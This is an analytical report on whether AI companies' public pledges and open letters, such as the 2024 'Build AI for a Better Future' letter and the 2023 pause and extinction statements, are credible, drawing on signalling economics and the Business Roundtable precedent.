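# Public pledges, mission statements and open letters by AI companies, and whether critics believe them

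## What a public pledge can and cannot show

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often promise publicly to build the technology responsibly and for human benefit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all done so. A pledge, or commitment, is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding. Some critics regard such pledges as publicity, while others take them seriously enough to complain when a company departs from them. Both reactions raise the question of how much an outsider can learn about a company from what it promises.

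Pledges take several forms, for different audiences. Founders write a founding mission when they set up a company, to state its purpose to the public and to the recruits, donors and investors they hope to attract. An open letter is a short text that people or companies sign and publish for anyone to read, such as the one the investment firm SV Angel organised for AI companies in 2024. A voluntary commitment is a pledge that companies agree on with a government and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Its first audience is the officials who must decide whether to regulate. A frontier safety framework is a longer, more technical document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Regulators, customers, rivals and the company's own staff can all read it.

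The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes safety frameworks as if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain protections in place if a certain dangerous situation arises. People who disagree about whether major risks are close can still agree on such a commitment. A founding mission has no if-then structure, so an outsider must decide what it means before judging whether a company has kept it.

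### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. The economist Joseph Farrell (1987) described it as communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". Cheap talk can still carry information, but whether it does depends on what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. In the first case, Sally is happy only in a job that suits her. With high ability, she gets a payoff of 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an easy one; with low ability, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe what she says about her ability. In the second case, the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so a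 low-ability Sally would get 2 from it instead of 0. She now wants Rayco to think she has high ability whether or not she does, so Rayco learns nothing from what she says.

A company that promises to develop AI responsibly gains if regulators, customers and recruits believe it, whether or not it is careful. Its interests partly overlap with theirs, since no company wants its own product to cause a disaster. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of partial overlap, using a sender whose private information is a point on a scale. In equilibrium, the sender divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval the point falls in. Under the paper's assumptions, the message becomes more informative as the preferences of sender and receiver grow more alike.

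Farrell and Rabin give the intuition. Suppose Sally's ability is *t*, but she wants Rayco to believe it is somewhat higher, *t* + *b*. If she could name an exact figure, she would inflate it, Rayco would discount it, and she would inflate it further. If Rayco attends only to a few broad descriptions, she may not be tempted to claim the next one up, because it would exaggerate her ability enough to land her in a job she cannot handle. The larger *b* is, the broader the descriptions have to be. Vague language is therefore roughly what to expect from a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's. A company that describes itself as "responsible" may be saying something true, as precisely as it can while still being believed.

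Farrell and Rabin concede that ignoring cheap talk altogether is always consistent with rationality, but they think it absurd to do so when the speaker has no motive to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" They add that people lie less than game theory predicts, though that may not hold for a company's communications department.

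### Costly signals

When a company's words don't convince critics, its actions may. A costly signal is an act or promise that would burden an insincere party more than a sincere one. The economic theory comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which concerns employers who cannot see how able an applicant is.

Spence's example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker will skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, so *y*\* must exceed 1. A more productive worker will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, reaching it costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, for a raise of 1. Only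 the more productive workers get the education, so the employer can use it to tell the two groups apart.

Put in terms of AI companies, the separating condition is:

cost to a sincere firm < reward for sending the signal < cost to an insincere firm

The reward might be public goodwill, easier hiring or lighter regulation. If even an insincere firm would give up less by sending the signal than the reward is worth, every firm sends it. No firm sends it for the reward if even a sincere one would have to give up more than the reward is worth.

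Expense alone therefore does not make a signal credible. A large gift to a safety charity costs a careful company the same as a careless one, so it mainly shows that the donor is rich. An outside inspection is more informative because a company that already tests its models well has little to fear from it, while one that cuts corners must either change its practice or let the inspector find out. A signal also doesn't have to do any good in itself. In Spence's example, education adds nothing to productivity, and when the two groups are equal in size, everyone would be better off if nobody signalled.

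Reputation can give AI companies a reason to keep their pledges that Spence's model leaves out. Spence assumed that signallers are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. Frontier developers are few and make promises year after year, so if a company breaks one promise, people may trust its next one less. This gives the company a reason to keep its promises only if outsiders notice the breach and hold it against the company.

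Some invented numbers show how much difference the cost can make. An observer starts out 50% confident that a firm is responsible. Suppose that 95% of responsible firms would sign a certain open letter, and so would 90% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the observer's confidence after seeing the firm's signature should be

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The signature has moved the observer by about one percentage point. Now suppose that 60% of responsible firms would accept a costly inspection, against 10% of the others. If the firm accepts, confidence rises to

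(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.86

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 95 to 90 for the letter and 60 to 10 for the inspection. The inspection is far better evidence, even though 40% of the responsible firms decline it and a few of the others accept it despite the risk. A sceptic who starts at 20% ends at 21% after a firm signs the letter and at 60% after a firm agrees to the inspection. A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. Only 5% of responsible firms would refuse, against 10% of the rest, so a refusal lowers the first observer's estimate from 50% to about 33%.

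### Four ways to make a promise costly

Political scientists have sorted costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek derived the four possible combinations in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), while studying threats and promises between states. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

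| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes: the sender can earn the cost back by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

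A public pledge backed by nothing else belongs in the first row, if it belongs in the table at all. Making the pledge damages the company's reputation only if the company breaks it and people care. That harm would matter to some companies and hardly at all to others, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about such harm differently from governments.

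Quek distinguishes installment costs that the sender cannot escape from those it could stop incurring. The second kind needs something else, such as a penalty for stopping, to make it believable. A promise to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI company, is of the second kind as long as the company can remove them.

Quek also ran experiments on how people perceive the four kinds of signal. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than one with no cost, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. These results concern relations between states, and they measure whether an audience believes a signal, not whether it is right to believe it. Still, they give a company little reason to expect that a small sacrifice will make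 its pledge much more credible.

Promises about a technology are also harder to trust when the technology may change the position of whoever holds it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two difficulties. The first, power shift, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial beside the gains from breaking the promise once the technology exists. The second, type shift, is that intentions change, because new people take over or the current ones change their minds. Both difficulties seem to apply to companies. A fine or bad press may deter a firm with modest revenue but have little effect on one that expects to lead a vast new industry, and a chief executive's promise binds a successor only if something external enforces it. However, companies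 answer to courts, shareholders and customers in a way that great powers do not, so a legislature or a contract can supply penalties that no one can impose on the United States.

*Decoding Intentions* also covers actions that companies take without making a pledge. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count that delay as a signal with installment costs. An outsider who saw only the delay would have had to rule out the more ordinary explanation that Claude was not ready.

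### Watching conduct

Sarita Rosenstock, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, prefers evidence of that sort to pledges. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), she argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because it would have to go together reliably with ethical behaviour and nothing in the statement ensures that. Even if the people who draft a set of principles describe their own intentions honestly, the document can still be useless as a guide to what the company will do, because competition and internal pressure, which the drafters do not control, shape the company's behaviour.

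She therefore suggests looking for signals that are hard to fake, because asking how to make commitments credible may be the wrong question. That question sets up a contest where every company wants the benefit of making a promise without the burden of keeping it, and outsiders, who may have no power to demand anything, try to close each loophole. The tasks are often too complex for outsiders to judge compliance anyway. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, since a slow gazelle could not make the leap. Bright colours on a frog suggest poison, but harmless frogs can have them too. Companies give off signals in the ordinary course of business, and outsiders can also ask for practices tied to the behaviour they care about, such as audits.

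This seems right about the weakness of bare statements, but it is less clear that conduct is easier to interpret. Rosenstock herself observes that developers nearly always know more than the people who watch them, and that a company can mislead with true information, for instance by publishing a good score on one measure and omitting a poor score on a related one. She also warns that once outsiders reward some visible behaviour, companies will produce it for the reward, and it will no longer show what it used to. A pledge can make conduct easier to interpret because it sets out in advance what would count as a failure. Without one, supporters and critics can each interpret a company's decision to delay a product, or not to, as they like. If the company promised beforehand to delay under stated conditions, they can check whether those conditions arose.

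### Ethics washing

Critics who think a company's pledges are for show often accuse it of ethics washing, meaning that it uses ethical language to improve its image or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. *AI-washing* (2025) uses the legal scholar Elettra Bietti's definition of the term: superficial ethical practices, without real commitment, that serve to hold off critics and regulators. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a similar, earlier complaint by Ben Wagner about AI ethics in general. He wrote that companies and others treat ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option when they cannot or will not regulate.

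Ethics washing and cheap talk are different charges. Cheap talk describes incentives, and a sincere company can engage in it. Ethics washing adds a claim about motive, which is hard to prove, and a claim about conduct, which outsiders can sometimes test. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, makes the claim about conduct when it describes ethics as a "reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", with decisions driven by product plans, release cycles and partnerships. On that reading, outsiders can test a pledge by looking for a decision that went against the company's commercial plans because of it. If there is none over several years, either the pledge never conflicted with those plans or the company put the plans first.

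### Four questions for every case

The literature suggests four questions to ask about any pledge:

1. Is it specific?
2. Can outsiders check it?
3. Does keeping it cost the company anything?
4. Does anything follow if the company breaks it?

These four questions are this report's own way of comparing unlike cases, and none of the authors above proposes them as a set. The last three invert Farrell's description of cheap talk. A pledge that fails all four may still be sincere, but an outsider has very little evidence to judge it by.

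The first question matters because a company can reinterpret a loosely worded promise without breaking it. Rosenstock compares this to a shopkeeper, who can cheat more easily when selling by the "bushel" than by the kilogram. The second question is a matter of degree. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are claims that the listener can verify, so a speaker may stay silent but cannot lie. Most pledges by AI companies fall somewhere between the two.

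The cost of keeping a pledge can be a misleading test of sincerity when used alone, because a company that plans to break the pledge will never pay that cost. Suppose a pledge brings goodwill worth $3 million and would cost a careless company $10 million to keep. If there is no penalty for breaking it, the careless company can sign, do nothing and gain the $3 million. With an $8 million penalty, it would lose $5 million by signing and breaking the pledge, or $7 million by signing and keeping it, so it does better not to sign. A careful company that already does most of what the pledge requires, and would spend only $2 million on the rest, still gains $1 million by signing. This assumes that outsiders catch every breach. If they catch one in four, the expected penalty falls to $2 million, and the careless company again gains by signing and breaking the pledge.

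## The 2024 letter "Build AI for a Better Future"

On 4 March 2024 the venture capitalist Ron Conway and his investment firm, SV Angel, published an open letter titled "Build AI for a Better Future". OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Hugging Face and Mistral AI signed it, along with many start-ups and investment firms and a few celebrities, such as the musician will.i.am. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI a few days earlier, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission, and journalists connected the two events from the start. Davalos (2024), in *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*, reported the signing and the lawsuit in a single headline.

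The list of signatories grew quickly at first. It had 179 names on the day of publication, according to DailyAI's *Tech companies sign letter to “Build AI for a Better Future”* (2024), and 285 the next day, according to Silicon Republic (2024). Within days the total had passed 300, the figure in TechTarget's *Open letter promising better AI for the future lacks action*. Growth then slowed, with only about 400 more names added in over two years. On 1 August 2026 the counter on the letter's website, SV Angel's *Build AI for a Better Future*, showed 701. The signatories are not all companies, since anyone can sign through a form on the site that requires a first name, a last name and an email address.

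### What the signatories committed themselves to

The letter is nine sentences long. In the first, the signatories call on everyone to "build, broadly deploy, and use AI" to improve people's lives. They then say that the purpose of AI is human thriving, and that it is on course to improve daily life through tutors, translation tools, medical diagnosis, scientific research and assistants that people can talk to. In the fourth sentence, they predict that the effects of AI will resemble those of the printing press, the combustion engine, electricity and the internet.

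The letter first mentions risk in its fifth sentence, which says the balance of good and bad effects will depend on what humans do and how thoughtfully they do it. The sixth calls it "our collective responsibility" to make choices that maximise the benefits and mitigate the risks. The next two both say that everyone has a role in shaping AI, from the people who develop products to those who share their hopes and concerns. The signatories promise nothing themselves until the ninth sentence, where they say they are "committed to building AI that will contribute to a better future for humanity" and invite others to join.

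That promise is so vague that executives could describe almost anything an AI company might do as contributing to a better future. Mistral and Stability AI used their entries on the site to advertise open models, which other people can download and run, while OpenAI kept its leading models closed. Companies that disagreed about something this basic could all sign without changing course.

Outsiders cannot check the promise either, because the letter sets no measure of success or deadline and does not commit its signatories to report to anyone. An AI company can keep the promise without changing what it does, since building AI is already its business. Breaking it carries no penalty, and even damage to the company's reputation is unlikely, because a critic would first have to show that the company broke the promise.

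The signatories recommend only one course of action: building AI and deploying it broadly. A company that held back a model because of safety worries could defend its decision by citing the sixth sentence, but it would be doing less of what the signatories call for in the first.

Many signatories added a line or two beneath the text, and many of these lines describe a product. OpenAI mentioned its 2 million developers and 100 million weekly users, Phind offered to help programmers "10X their productivity", and B12 introduced its AI website builder. A few signatories wrote about conduct. Salesforce wrote of giving people the tools to use AI "safely, accurately, and ethically", and a co-founder of the software firm TigerEye promised that the company would build to the highest security standards. TigerEye's promise is the closest to one an auditor could check, but it does not name the standards.

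### The critics

Chirag Shah, a professor in the Information School at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that the letter made him furious "because it's a nothing letter". He compared it to saying that we should all be good people without explaining how. He also worried that attention to such statements would distract people from real work on responsible AI. An example of that work appeared the same week, on 5 March, when a group based at MIT published a letter asking AI companies for basic protections for researchers who independently evaluate their systems. Anyone can find out whether a company has granted those protections.

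Sharon Goldman wrote in a VentureBeat column that she could not work out the letter's purpose, audience or timing. She said the public wanted answers about privacy, bias, jobs, elections and warfare, and she found it insulting to people's intelligence that the letter gave none. The previous October, she had complained that AI companies were doing a poor job of explaining why society should go through the upheaval of building the technology at all. Her objection is therefore partly that the letter fails even as persuasion, since it offers readers who doubt that the benefits outweigh the risks five examples of benefits but none of risks.

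Some early readers were harsher. DailyAI collected reactions that included "PR junk" and "totally vacuous", the second from a critic who objected that the letter did not mention extinction, lost livelihoods or a geopolitical arms race. The letter's brevity does not quite excuse these omissions, because one prominent signatory, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had signed a short warning about extinction the previous May.

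Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, objected that Conway's letter came from the companies with the power to make changes and was addressed to "everyone". She reminded Goldman of the open letters of 2017 to 2021, in which technology workers demanded changes from the large companies that could make them, for example by protesting against Google's work with the Pentagon. Whittaker thought that Conway's letter was meant to "signal the benevolent intentions of the very firms who could make changes" while those firms disowned their power to make them. She also faulted it for lacking any clear commitment to measure and report progress.

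The letter's wording supports her claim. From the fifth sentence to the eighth, the responsible party is "we as humans" or "all of us". A student who uses a chatbot for homework and the company that trained it both have "a role to play". The letter does not distinguish the two roles, so if the chatbot does harm, a reader cannot tell which of them should have acted differently.

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, answered with a parody called "Build 'AI' for a More Exploitative Future". It asks everyone to hand over their data and accept less secure jobs so that "tech barons" can grow richer. Its argument is that the original letter counts benefits to humanity in general and leaves out who gives something up for them and who receives them. A parody cannot show that AI will do what Bender fears, but the letter contains nothing about data or employment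 that would contradict her.

Michael Bennett, an adviser on AI law and policy at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that some people could see the letter as an attempt to repair OpenAI's image after Musk's lawsuit. It felt "a little bit like a PR response from OpenAI's perspective", he said, but OpenAI did not seem to have initiated it.

The timing fits the suspicion, since OpenAI signed a letter about humanity within days of Musk accusing it of putting profit ahead of humanity. But SV Angel invests in AI start-ups and had its own reasons to promote the technology, and Musk had not sued most of the other signatories. The letter had 179 signatures on its first day, so Conway may also have started collecting them before Musk sued. OpenAI could still have welcomed a convenient letter that someone else had written, which is roughly what Bennett suggested, but the dates alone cannot show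 whether it did.

### What signatories and sympathisers can reply

On the day the letter appeared, Altman explained on X why he had signed. In the post, which Silicon Republic reproduced, he said he was "excited for the spirit of this letter" and praised Conway for rallying the industry. He wrote that AI progress would be one of the biggest factors in improving people's quality of life and that "we need to build it and make it widely available". He did not mention restraint. If Altman read the letter correctly, it endorses building AI and spreading it, and critics who look for safety measures in it are looking for something it was not meant to provide.

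The press probably added to the confusion. Davalos's headline said OpenAI had agreed to build AI "responsibly", and TechTarget described a pledge to build "responsible AI". The letter's nine sentences contain neither word, and the closest phrase is "collective responsibility". So Altman has a fair answer to the complaint that the letter is a poor safety pledge. But if the letter is an endorsement of AI, nobody should count a signature on it as evidence that the signatory is careful.

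One could also defend the letter as a way of setting norms. Once rival companies have publicly agreed that they share a responsibility to mitigate risks, each will find it more awkward to claim later that the risks are someone else's problem. Employees and journalists can quote the words back to them. This happens even with vague corporate statements, as the case below shows, but it works only when people can recognise conduct that contradicts the words. The phrase "mitigate the risks" makes this hard, because a company could claim to have done so whether it tested a model for a week or a year.

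Bennett expected the letter's significance to grow over the following two or three weeks, and thought it would probably become "an element of a broader strategy at the industry level". There is little sign that either happened. In August 2026 the website still had only the original text, the form and the list of names, and did not report anything the signatories had done as a result.

Conway later took part in an industry campaign. Fortune (2025) listed him among the supporters of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). He was still a backer in May 2026, alongside OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The group's main goal is to elect candidates who favour federal AI policy over separate rules in each state. This could be seen as the broader strategy that Bennett had in mind, but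 nothing shows that it grew out of the letter. Whether Conway's support for the group is consistent with the letter depends on whether one thinks that state laws reduce the risks of AI or mainly obstruct its benefits.

### A precedent with data: the Business Roundtable

Comparing companies that signed such a letter with similar companies that did not would show whether signing predicts anything. Researchers have made this comparison for an older statement, the Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, which the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published in August 2019. In that statement, 181 chief executives declared a "fundamental commitment" to all their stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In 1997 the Roundtable had said that managers and directors owe their paramount duty to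 stockholders.

Like Conway's letter, the statement creates no enforceable duty. It is somewhat more specific because it identifies groups of people whose treatment researchers can look up.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the companies involved for signs that the signatories themselves regarded the statement as important. Bebchuk reported in a presentation that chief executives had generally joined without seeking approval from their boards. In an opinion piece, Shareholder Forum's *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), the two argued that the most plausible explanation is that the executives did not think they were committing their companies to a major change. They also considered the kinder explanation that the executives believed their companies already treated stakeholders well, but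 pointed out that even then signing was not a major step.

Chuck Robbins, the chief executive of Cisco and a signatory, said that the statement reflected how the company had already been thinking, and that it had not suddenly decided to do more for communities.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also read the companies' governance documents. They found no mention of stakeholders at 68% of the companies whose leaders sat on the Roundtable's own board, Board Agenda (2021) reported. In a follow-up study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they concluded that the statement was not a meaningful commitment and that nobody had planned or expected it to improve how companies treat stakeholders. They thought it might mainly insulate corporate leaders from shareholders and deter action by politicians and regulators. The test involving boards is easy and would also work for AI companies.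 A journalist could ask each company that signed Conway's letter whether its directors had voted on it.

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) examined conduct instead. They compared 141 listed companies among the original signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighting the others to match the signatories as a group in size, profitability, growth and other financial characteristics. They compared federal penalties, carbon emissions, lobbying and subsidies, mainly for 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement.

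| Measure | Signatories compared with the weighted group |
|---|---|
| Any violation of federal rules | 21.2 percentage points more likely |
| Labour violation | 14.3 percentage points more likely |
| Environmental violation | 10.8 percentage points more likely |
| Carbon emissions per dollar of revenue, from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | Higher |
| Spending on lobbying | 4.4 times as much |

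The signatories did not improve relative to the others after signing. Their total emissions may have fallen somewhat, but emissions per dollar of revenue did not, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal suspect that the companies were producing less and had not become cleaner. They note that the lobbying gap shrinks substantially when they leave out companies that did no lobbying. They found no difference in executive pay, board independence or major settlements over wages and discrimination. The period after signing was short and began with the pandemic. Adding a year of data both before and after signing gave similar results, but slower improvements could have come later.

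One finding bears directly on the theory of costly signals. By November 2022, another 59 companies had signed. They ran less risk than the first 181 because they had already seen how investors and the public reacted. If risk made the signature credible, the early signatories should have been the better-behaved group. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the early signatories had worse records than their peers on violations and emissions, while the later ones were no different from companies that never signed, though this second result rests on only 40 companies. The researchers suggest that the early signatories had more to gain from looking good, possibly because it diverted regulators' attention from their records, but admit that they cannot test this directly.

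Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, defend the statement. They accept that the signatories never stopped putting shareholders first, and they call Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence for this highly persuasive, but they deny that it makes a signature worthless. They argue that an executive can work for shareholders and still believe that treating employees well benefits shareholders in the long run, and that investors would like to know which executives believe this. Colin Mayer had replied similarly to Bebchuk and Tallarita, arguing that companies can often serve stakeholders and shareholders at the same time.

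Dammann and Lawrence also argue that a signature is a costly signal, though a "fuzzy" one. A chief executive who signs and then treats people badly risks a reputation for hypocrisy as well as the usual bad publicity, and newspapers did point out which signatories had laid off workers during the pandemic. In Dammann and Lawrence's data, signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories also had higher ESG scores (commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record), and their scores on employees and communities later improved.

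Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ratings, but they argue that the ratings reflect how much a company discloses, not how it behaves. Dammann and Lawrence reply that this dispute does not affect their case, since a signature is useful to any investor who wants to predict the ratings. That is a reasonable answer for investors, but it does not help an employee who wants to know whether the factory is safe. Federal penalties are better evidence of safety. The withdrawals from Russia are a stronger argument, because leaving a country is conduct and hard to fake, but the difference between signatories and other companies was small.

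Perhaps the companies that sign are the ones that care most about their image. Such companies would publish more about themselves, earn higher ratings, and leave Russia sooner once staying became embarrassing, but they could still incur more penalties for violations that the public seldom hears about. This would fit both sets of findings, though neither study tested it.

AI companies may not behave like the Roundtable's members, but Dammann and Lawrence's argument for the Roundtable statement is much weaker when applied to Conway's letter, because it depends on an audience that can spot hypocrisy. Layoffs, for example, look bad at a company that has just declared its commitment to employees. In an interview with Columbia Business School, Rajgopal named customers as the best remaining check on companies while no one can enforce their commitments, and gave the boycotts of Nike over child labour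 as an example. Nike's customers had a particular practice to object to, whereas a customer who wanted to hold OpenAI or Google to Conway's letter would first have to decide what a worse future for humanity looks like, and then show that the company's product had contributed to it.

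## The 2023 letters on pausing AI and on extinction

A year before Conway's letter, people in and around the AI industry signed two letters warning of danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first in March 2023 and asked AI companies to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the second in May. It ranked the risk from AI alongside that of nuclear war, and was the only one of the two that Altman signed.

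### A request to stop for six months

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

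The request exempted existing products and research that did not go beyond GPT-4. The signatories quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and replied, "That point is now."

The pause letter is far more specific than Conway's, though Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noticed that it did not define "powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute partly addressed the missing definition in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) by suggesting a limit on the computation used in a training run.

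The letter was a request rather than a pledge, since most signatories trained no large models and were asking others to give something up. Early signatories included computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few ran AI companies, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but neither company had a model that rivalled GPT-4. No executive of a major developer backed the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, and referred him to an old blog post.

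### Why people signed it

Few signatories expected a pause. For an MIT course that spring, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and to nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, a 26% response rate. Of these, 21 gave interviews and the rest filled in a form. The interviewees approved how the paper represented them.

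Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter and worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs. They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

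Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is small and leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. People with something to explain may also have been more likely to reply, but that bias should not affect what the study shows about signatures as evidence. Even if all 106 people who did not reply agreed with every word of the letter, an outsider reading the list could not have told them from Vardi.

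The study is less useful for understanding why executives signed the second letter, because few of the people it covers ran companies that stood to gain or lose.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed under the *Statement on AI Risk* include Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers had confirmed each signature by email or in person, and that Meta's leaders had not signed. The Future of Life Institute had been less careful with its letter, which leaked early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign.

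The extinction statement does not specify who should act or how. A government could respond by funding research, and a company by hiring one more safety researcher or by shutting down. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that the new one left out the pause. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the statement's brevity, saying that a longer text can bury its main message and that people object to small details.

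The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh at her. She has less reason to keep quiet once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading labs have signed. A statement can have this effect even if signing it commits no one to anything, as long as readers believe at least some of the signatories.

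### What the signatories did next

None of the large developers announced a pause. In the year after the extinction statement, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Claude 3, Google released Gemini, and OpenAI released GPT-4o. The companies also made commitments to governments, which this report covers later. In March 2024 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each of which had executives who had signed the extinction statement, signed Conway's call to build AI and deploy it broadly. None of this violated the extinction statement, which did not commit its signatories to any action.

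Neil Armstrong-sized gaps between word and deed are easier to find in Musk's case.

Elon Musk signed the March letter, and a Nevada filing shows that he had already formed an AI company. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* dates the incorporation to 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter. Musk announced the company, xAI, on 12 July, as Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. Hendrycks became an adviser to the company. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival start-up Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride that he disapproved of "signing a six month pause while you're trying to accelerate your own effort".

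The day Musk signed is less certain. Struckman and Kupiec report that the institute had collected hundreds of signatures in the weeks before publication, so he may have signed before or after the incorporation. Either way, readers of the letter in March did not know that one of its best-known signatories was setting up a competitor to OpenAI.

The matter came up again when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial. In a counterclaim, OpenAI (2025) had accused him of setting out to "build a direct competitor", and The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to ‘take down’ AI rival* quotes its claim, made as his opponent in the suit, that he backed the pause "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". On 30 April 2026, when Musk finished testifying (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk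 replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who place xAI's incorporation after the letter, although the Nevada filing contradicts this. His answer comes close to Farrell's definition of cheap talk.

Musk did not violate the letter's terms, since xAI had no model near GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 and could have spent all six months catching up. The pause would have suited him for the same reason.

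### Do warnings advertise the product?

Many critics thought both letters helped to sell AI. Bender said the March letter added to the hype its signatories claimed to worry about, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI serves the "marketing strategy" of someone in Altman's position. Meyer thought the extinction statement attracted executives because it promoted the technology as powerful without limiting what they could do.

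This explanation of why people signed works poorly for the academics. Bengio was not selling a chatbot, and Hinton had just left Google, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. The explanation fits executives better, but not perfectly. Meta also had AI to promote, but its leaders did not sign. Altman had also voiced his fears before OpenAI existed. The Daily Beast quotes him writing in early 2015 that superhuman AI is "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A sceptic can answer that he proposed an AI lab to Musk that May, so he may already have had something to promote.

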